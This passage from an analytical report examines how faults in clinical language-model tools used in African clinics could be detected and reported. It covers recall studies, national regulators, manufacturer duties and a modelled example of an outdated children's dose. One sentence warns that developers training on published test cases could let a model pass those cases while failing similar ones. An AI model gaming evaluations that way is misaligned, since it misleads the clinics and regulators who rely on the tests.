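| Timing | 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors | How people used the device |

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, as some devices were recalled more than once. The share of recalls that came within a year was about twice the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. More than half of the events were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 had been open for over three years.

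Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Testing may have caught faults before launch, but the tested devices may also have differed in other ways. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found only weak evidence of a link between published studies and recalls.

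In the same study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither a matching report in MAUDE nor a matching European notice, which is discouraging for anyone relying on incident reports. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. But in many cases the manufacturer seems to have learned of the fault in other ways, such as through its own tests or complaints that never became public reports.

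A median of 458 days would also be slow for a hosted language model. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 this month, after offering it for only about 490 days. If language model recalls were equally slow, nearly half would come too late for that version.

Recall counts may also miss most repairs. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9 percent of AI devices for radiology had received new software versions. Presumably some of those updates fixed faults and others added features.

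More recent counts are higher but hard to interpret. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,401 reports on devices that use AI from 2021 to October 2025. One such device is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Without knowing how many operations involved TruDi, nobody can tell from the reports whether it became more dangerous.

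All of these studies concern commercial devices, mostly for radiology, so they provide little evidence about language models under either arrangement. The FDA cleared a narrow language-model function from UpDoc in December 2025, after both recall studies had stopped collecting data. An open-weight model that a clinic had adapted for its own use would not have appeared in the studies.

### African regulators and foreign recalls

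The WHO *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) shows that the share of states in WHO's African Region with an authority mandated to regulate devices rose from 51 percent in 2021 to 85 percent by 2025. But a mandate does not guarantee funding for inspectors, and only 25 of the 47 countries regularly survey the market for all medical products.

WHO considers the regulators of Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe to be stable and well functioning. The regulators of the other 40 countries in its African region, including Kenya, don't have that rating. WHO also lists inadequate funding and limited capacity to regulate innovative products among the region's problems, and language models would strain that capacity more than most products.

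The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after launch, but *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency has limited authority to do so and lacks the resources to do it much more often. More funding alone would not remove the limits on its authority.

Many countries therefore rely partly on decisions made elsewhere. Muchangi (2025), in *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approval*, reports that Kenya has agreed to accept FDA authorisation for some medical products by December 2026. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warns that US clearance often helps devices enter poorer countries where nobody has tested them. Lunde reports that researchers had tested only three of the cleared devices for effects on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

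A country that accepts foreign approvals also needs to hear about foreign recalls. There is little documentation of whether recall notices reach African clinics, but there are reasons to doubt that they do so reliably. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators and found that a product's name may differ between countries, that regulators usually keep approvals and recalls in separate databases, and that most databases don't mark which devices use AI. A clinic in Mombasa would probably depend on its distributor to pass on a warning.

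This matters less for a hosted model, which the integrator can replace for every clinic at once. A downloaded model could be even harder to recall than a faulty X-ray machine, because a manufacturer normally knows who bought the machine.

### When a language model is a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. In Kenya, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, according to RegDesk's *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*. US, UK and EU definitions are similar.

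A nurse might check doses every day with a general chatbot that its developer never offered for that purpose. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, say it is unclear how EU device law treats such models. If a firm builds an application on the same model for a medical purpose, the application is a device. If it falls into a medium-risk class or higher, it also counts as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

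A 2016 US law removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, the software must, among other conditions, advise a health professional rather than a patient, and the professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently instead of relying primarily on it.

The FDA relaxed its approach to clinical decision support software in January 2026. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*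 says, for example, that software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from established data can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device.

It is debatable whether a language model could meet the independent-review condition. A model can generate reasons for its advice, but they may not reflect how it produced that advice. The exemption also assumes that the reader can judge the software's recommendations. In Kano, health workers were barely more likely to follow the model's good recommendations than its bad ones.

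If a tool is exempt from regulation as a medical device, its manufacturer also doesn't have to tell the FDA when the tool gives dangerous advice. Countries that rely on FDA authorisation can't do so for such a tool, because the FDA never reviewed it.

### Who the manufacturer is

An integrator that builds a medical tool on a vendor's model will usually look like the manufacturer, because the integrator gives the product its medical purpose. The FDA's discussion paper takes the same approach and suggests that the agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the underlying model on its own (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model, but the company selling the device would still have to prove that the device was safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

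That puts the legal duty on the company with less information. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies building on someone else's model may not know how the developer trained it, what its limits are or when it changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers should handle changes the developer makes. One idea is for developers to commit to notifying manufacturers of updates, but this would be voluntary.

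If the same approach applied to Penda's tool, OpenAI might have no duty to report failures of GPT-4o, and it isn't clear who would. EasyClinic builds the record software, but Penda writes the prompt that has a general model give clinical advice. Unless the two companies agree in advance who must report failures, each could assume the other is responsible.

It is less certain whether a clinic that retrains an open-weight model is its manufacturer. Google's terms for MedGemma, one such model, already leave regulatory approval to the people who deploy it. If a clinic trains the model to recommend treatments, it has chosen the model's medical purpose and could well be the manufacturer.

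Some rules in the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation could apply. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. Hospitals can make devices for their own use without meeting most of the requirements, but they must review their experience with the device and correct any faults. A hospital that adapted a model for its own wards might qualify for this exemption. Jacaranda, which answers mothers' questions in several countries, would find it harder to argue that its model was for in-house use.

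The duty to report can require an operator with its own model to investigate itself. The founder who built the Nigerian platform alone would have to receive complaints, decide which were serious and send them to the regulator, work that a large device company gives to a department. Ong, Ning and colleagues also warn that the sources of training data become harder to trace when third parties freely retrain open models.

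### What the rules say in five countries

Kenya's situation is the best documented, but accounts of it conflict. In April 2026, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board issued a guideline on medical device software. The Star's *New rules set for health apps, medical software* (2026) describes it as published and already binding on manufacturers. Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, calls it a draft, and Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, wrote in May that the board was still drafting the rules. A company would be wise to confirm the guideline's status with the board.

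Kenya has legally binding rules on safety monitoring. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* define pharmacovigilance to include "any other possible health product related problem". That could cover problems with a language model if the board treats the model as a health product. Before the trial at Penda, the board decided that the tool was outside its scope. But Ngugi reports that the new guideline covers AI systems that help clinicians make decisions, so the board might decide differently today.

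The guideline would give investigators much of what they need. Ouma reports that manufacturers would have to control software versions, trace errors to particular versions and datasets, monitor performance in use and report to the board every year. Manufacturers of systems that keep learning would also need a way to return to an earlier version.

Other requirements would be difficult for vendor-managed services to meet. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on devices, told The Star that AI tools need training on Kenyan data, and that developers must show they store data in Kenya and don't share it with third parties. OpenAI offers no data storage in Africa, and an integrator using its model sends patient notes to a third party whenever a clinician asks for advice. An open-weight model on a server in Nairobi could meet these requirements much more easily. But a small local team might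 struggle with the clinical evidence and annual reports, which The Star expects to raise costs for start-ups.

The other countries are at different stages:

- **Rwanda.** Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) covers AI. The document still has a placeholder where its reference number should be, so it may not be the final version. This matters for Horizon 1000, which is starting in Rwanda.
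- **South Africa.** The regulator set out its expectations in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It licenses manufacturers, but in September 2025 it had not begun registering individual devices, which regulations from 2016 require. Ong, Kale and colleagues found no public database of device incidents there.
- **India.** The government added software to the legal definition of a device in 2020. *Study of Adverse Events Associated With the Use of Medical Devices* describes the national Materiovigilance Programme, which collects reports of harm from devices. The public can't search those reports.
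- **Nigeria.** The regulator has WHO's higher rating, but that rating concerns how well the agency works. It doesn't settle whether a tool like the one tested in Kano needs approval.

An exporter can't assume that meeting one country's rules will satisfy another's. Kenya's guideline follows the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that publishes shared standards. But the forum's latest draft on AI, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), states that it doesn't imply national rules are converging.

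In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multi-modal models, a category that includes models like GPT-4o. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for use in health care, as far as resources permit. It also recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties when a model is used on a large scale, with published results broken down by user group. Such audits could detect differences in a model's performance between languages that no single incident report would reveal. The guidance isn't binding, and a country that can't afford market surveillance would need help to pay for the audits.

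Clinics can settle some of these questions before their regulators do. ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, is recruiting hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers to agree in advance on how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A clinic in Kenya could put both in its contract with an integrator and name the company that will report a dangerous answer to the board.

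## How sharing reports changes the time needed to find a failure

A regulator may not be able to tell from a single report of a dangerous answer whether the model, the notes or the health worker was at fault. Several similar reports make a stronger case, but one operator could wait years for them. An invented example shows roughly how much time operators could save by pooling their reports.

### An outdated dose in 1 visit in 2,000

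Suppose a health ministry lowers the dose of a children's medicine. A language model that learned the old dose keeps recommending it, and this error affects 1 visit in 2,000. In one in ten of those visits, the child is visibly harmed. Health workers report 6 percent of these harms, and the authorities open an inquiry after three reports. Six percent is a high estimate for countries where most clinics have never reported a drug reaction.

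This formula gives the average number of patients who receive the bad advice before the inquiry starts:

patients exposed before the inquiry = reports needed ÷ (share visibly harmed × share reported)

Here the calculation is 3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.06) = 500 patients. About 50 of them are visibly harmed, and 47 of those cases go unreported.

The number of visits and how often the model makes the mistake affect only how quickly the 500 patients accumulate, so the formula doesn't include them. In a network of clinics with 1,000 visits a day, one patient receives the bad advice every two days, so the third report arrives after about 1,000 days. In a hundred such networks, 50 patients receive it every day. If all the networks have the same fault and send their reports to one place, the third report arrives after about 10 days.

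| What the 100 networks share | Time until an inquiry | Patients who receive the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1,000 days in each network | About 50,000 |
| A warning, once one network has three reports of its own | About 127 days | About 6,300 |
| Every report | About 10 days | About 500 |

The warning comes much sooner than 1,000 days because, among 100 networks, one is likely to get its three reports early by chance. (The 127 days is a median, and the other times are averages.) Networks that don't want to share raw reports could therefore still prevent most of the exposure by sharing what they find. But more than ten times as many patients would receive the bad advice as if the networks shared every report.

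Chance also makes the wait hard to predict. A network working alone would usually receive its third report between seven months and six and a half years after the guideline change. The 100 networks together would usually receive theirs within 2 to 24 days.

Three reports are enough only if staff rarely report wrong children's doses for other reasons. If each network sent one unrelated report a year, a pool of 100 networks would receive three such reports every 11 days, even if the model had no fault. Analysts would therefore have to compare the number of reports with the number they expected, as drug safety centres do. Using the Uppsala centre's formula, they would need about 19 days to detect the outdated dose, and about 950 patients would receive it in that time. A single network would need more than five years to detect it.

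### From the third report to the repair

The new guideline makes every copy of the model outdated on the same day. If all 100 networks use one vendor-managed model, a shared register holds three reports by about day 10, all naming the same drug and model version. An engineer reruns the saved notes, gets the old dose again and tells the networks to add the new dose to their prompts. If they all do so within a day, about 50 more patients receive the old dose.

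The networks could instead run their own copies of one open-weight model. If none of their adaptations has changed this dose, the third report still arrives on about day 10. But some copies may be on phones that rarely connect to the internet. If the teams update their clinics at an even pace over 60 days, another 1,500 patients receive the old dose.

Reporting delays do far more harm when a fault affects this many clinics, because each day of delay exposes 50 more patients. Reports in Malawi took one to two months on average to reach the national centre, which would expose another 1,500 to 3,000 patients. Zimbabwe's median delay of 548 days would expose about 27,000 and cancel more than half of the benefit of sharing reports.

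### What a weekly audit would add

A network could also have doctors read 100 random records a week. If they recognised the outdated dose as wrong, they would find it about once every 20 weeks. About 70 patients in the network would receive it in that time, compared with 500 before the fault was found through reports. The audit finds the fault sooner because doctors can spot a wrong dose even when the child was not harmed.

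Doctors who trained before the dose changed may also remember the old one, so they may find the error harder to recognise than usual. If they missed it half the time, the average wait would double to 40 weeks. Even if they always recognised it, they would have a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in the first 20 weeks.

Networks could use sharing to make audits either faster or cheaper. If each of the 100 networks read 100 records a week and shared its findings, they would find the first case within a day or two. If each read only one record a week, finding the first case would still take about 20 weeks, but each network would pay about US$9 a week instead of US$917, at the fee Rutunda and colleagues paid in Rwanda.

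Operators that save the model's replies also don't have to wait for three reports. The first report would arrive after about 167 patients on average, and staff could then search the saved replies for the drug's name. This works under either arrangement if the records are in one place.

### Changes that favour one arrangement

The example assumes that all the networks have the same fault, and that someone collects the reports. Changing those assumptions can favour either side:

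| Change | Result for 100 networks | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor never receives the reports, and its customers don't share them with one another | About 50,000 patients | Local copies, if their teams share reports |
| Each local adaptation has a different fault | About 500 patients for each fault, or 50,000 for 100 faults | Vendor-managed service |
| A vendor's update introduces the fault everywhere at once | 50 patients a day from the first day | Local copies, or dated versions of hosted models |

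A vendor that receives only some of the reports loses much of its advantage. If one report in ten reached the vendor, it would receive its third after about 100 days and 5,000 patients.

Differences between local copies slow detection but also limit the damage. If only one team's adaptation has a fault, about 500 patients receive the bad advice over 1,000 days, and the other 99 networks are unaffected. Local adaptation does worse only if many teams introduce their own faults. HelpMum's two chatbots, one better than the original model and one worse, suggest this could easily happen.

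Introducing a vendor's update gradually would be unlikely to reveal a mistake this rare, so someone has to test for it. If five networks used the update for two weeks before the rest, about 35 patients would receive the old dose, and the chance of even one report would be less than one in five.

### HealthAI's network of regulators

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, is planning something close to the pooling in the example. It runs the Global Regulatory Network, which is intended to let governments share warnings about harm from AI in health care. The UK's regulator, the MHRA, was the first to join.

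HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 18 staff. Its funders include the governments of Norway, Singapore and the UK, Canada's IDRC, several foundations, the drug companies Merck KGaA and Johnson & Johnson, and Amazon Web Services. Amazon sells access to language models, so a future warning could concern a funder's product.

HealthAI's *What is the GRN?* lists the early warning system among the benefits of membership, but according to the annual report, HealthAI is still building it and expects to begin testing in the first quarter of 2027. HealthAI scheduled the trial launch of a different tool, a public directory of registered AI products, for its forum in London in November 2026. The directory could help a ministry identify a product named in a report, but it doesn't collect reports of harm.

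Poorer countries are well represented among the governments. The nine listed members are Brazil, India, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, the UK, Vietnam and Zambia. In slides presented in May, HealthAI (2026) counted a tenth country that had not yet been announced. It may be Rwanda, which finalised an agreement in late 2025, according to the annual report. Kenya and Nigeria, where some of the best documented clinical tools are in use, aren't on the list.

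Clinics and the companies that build their tools can't join, so an operator in Lusaka would have to report to the Zambian authorities and rely on them to pass the report on. Zambia seems to be taking part actively. Its health ministry and medicines regulator were on the programme in London, and 15 people attended HealthAI's first workshop in Lusaka in November 2025.

The time the system saves will depend on how soon members tell one another about a problem. If each regulator finishes its own inquiry first, finding the failure will take closer to the 127 days in the example than the 10. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, so they proposed their own. For a vendor-managed model used in several countries, a low threshold makes sense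 because the third report may come from another country.

### The OECD's reporting form

Regulators can combine reports more easily if they all ask for the same information. The OECD, funded by its mostly rich member governments, has designed a common form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

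For the outdated dose, some of the most useful items are optional, including the model's name and version, the date, the country and the steps needed to reproduce the failure. The form has no separate field for the prompt or the language of the exchange. Three health workers could each send a valid report about a child who received too much medicine, and an analyst might be unable to tell that the same model was responsible. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that adopt the form to make more items mandatory, so a health ministry could require the model's version.

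The form also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm, so a nurse who notices the old dose in time could report it. In the example, if staff reported 1 percent of the visits without visible harm as well as 6 percent of the harms, the third report would arrive after 200 patients instead of 500.

The OECD has designed a form for reporting AI incidents but does not yet have a service to receive the reports. It plans to accept public submissions through its online incident monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the submission process as still in development, 21 months after the form was published. Experts from India, Brazil and Mexico contributed to the form, but the acknowledgements name nobody from an African government or from an organisation that runs clinics.

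### Public incident databases

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies entirely on news coverage for now. A commercial service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out those that describe harm or possible harm from AI. The monitor held about 18,935 entries by November 2026. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* reports that 360 of the 6,926 incidents it counted for 2024, about 5 percent, were in health care.

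An entry in the monitor can report a research finding rather than harm to a patient. The OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot failed to recommend emergency care in more than half of serious cases, which is a useful warning to anyone using the same chatbot. But the outdated dose would appear in the monitor only if a journalist wrote about it, and by then someone would already have found it.

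Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. According to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the database has collected more than 5,000 reports and had over 400,000 active users in 2025. The project has a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI safety and compliance services.

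Few recent entries in the AI Incident Database concern clinical care. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams (27) and political influence campaigns (25). One of the few clinical entries was about the TruDi surgical navigation system. The database also includes a case from Kenya, where the public health insurer's AI system reportedly rejected legitimate hospital claims as fraudulent. That could affect patients' care, but it isn't a case of bad clinical advice.

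Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after noticing manipulated election videos in Kosovo, he searched older local news and found many cases that foreign media had ignored. An editor could search Kenyan or Nigerian news the same way, but would still miss failures that never reached the press.

Researchers who looked for health incidents in public collections found few. *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025) identified 82 health incidents in another public collection, the AIAAIC repository. A later study by Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) searched several public collections and found 295 incidents from 2012 to 2025, mainly from the US and UK. The Kenyan panel found harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 visits it reviewed at one chain of clinics. The definitions differ, since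 the panel also counted advice that hurt nobody, but the gap suggests that few incidents in clinics reach a public database.

The lack of any legal requirement is one reason. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, writes that most people have never heard of these databases and that vendors treat feedback from chatbot users as commercially sensitive. Reiter wants health services to search their own records instead. A Danish study of psychiatric notes found 38 cases in which a chatbot had harmed a patient, for example by reinforcing delusions. A health service with electronic notes could search for harm from clinical tools' advice in the same way, if staff recorded when they had used one.

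For now, these databases are more useful for learning what kinds of failure to test for than for detecting new failures. Finding no reports about a model is not evidence that it is safe.

### Monitoring by capability

Another way to gather enough cases is to combine those from different uses of a model that rely on the same ability. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends this approach, which it calls capability-based monitoring, and illustrates it with an invented hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up visits and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in all three, but not often enough in any one to see a pattern. When they combine the cases, they find that the model leaves things out once its input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the input for all three tasks.

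The same approach could speed up the discovery of the outdated dose. Suppose an operator's model also answers parents' text messages and drafts referral letters, and recommends the old dose equally often in each. If the operator counted reports from all three uses together, it would reach three reports after about 333 days instead of 1,000, though still after about 500 patients. The category has to be fairly narrow, because three wrong doses would probably go unnoticed in a general count of errors in clinical advice.

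A chain of clinics that uses a model for only one task has little to combine on its own. It would gain more from the "monitoring commons" in the same proposal, in which institutions would pool what they learn about the models they have in common. They would not have to exchange patient data or models, but would need to record their use of models in a standard format. The proposal suggests building on MedLog, a protocol for logging each use of AI in patient care. Few low-resource clinics could keep such records without help from their integrators.

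Nobody has yet shown that capability-based monitoring works. The proposal describes no hospital that uses it and names nobody to run or pay for the commons. Its authors acknowledge that many checks still need human reviewers, and that a hospital can't monitor every measure for every model by hand. They work at US institutions, and their funders include the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society.

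One of their recommendations is that when someone finds a weakness in one model, users of similar models should look for it too. This would already be useful to small operators, especially after a guideline change, since any model trained before the change may have learned the old dose. A report about GPT-4o could therefore prompt a clinic in Uganda to check its copy of MedGemma.

### Test cases that clinics could share

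The same proposal recommends keeping a database of example inputs to check whether a failure affects several tasks and whether a fix has worked. It also suggests that institutions share the errors they find and how they solved them. For operators with little money, sharing test cases may be the most practical option, because a test case can use an invented patient and reveal nothing confidential.

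A test case for the outdated dose would include a child's age, weight and symptoms, the correct new dose and the date of the guideline. Software, rather than a doctor, could check the dose in the model's reply. Each operator would run the case with its own prompt, since some operators' prompts might already include the new dose.

The number of runs needed depends on why the failure is rare. If the medicine comes up in only 1 visit in 2,000 but the model always gets the dose wrong, a single run will reveal the fault. If the medicine comes up in 1 visit in 50 and the model gets the dose wrong one time in 40, an operator would need about 120 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake. The model cost 4 US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial, so at that rate 120 runs would cost less than US$5.

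Operators should run the shared cases after every change they make. Those using a hosted model should also repeat the cases regularly, in case the vendor has changed the model. A local team with an unchanged copy can run them less often.

Shared tests catch only failures that someone has thought of, so operators would still need reports and audits to find new ones. If an answer key still contained the old dose, the test would pass a model that made the mistake it was meant to catch. Developers might also train on published cases, and a model could then pass those while failing similar ones. The organisation that manages the collection could reduce this risk by keeping some cases private and changing the details of others.

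Researchers in Rwanda and Nigeria have already built large sets of cases with local health staff or from local guidelines, and these could be a starting point. But research teams usually move on to other work after publishing a benchmark, and clinics would need someone to correct the answers whenever treatment changes. The health ministry is the obvious choice for doses in its own guidelines because it knows about each change first. It could send out a test case with each new guideline, so that clinics could check their tools before a child received the old dose.
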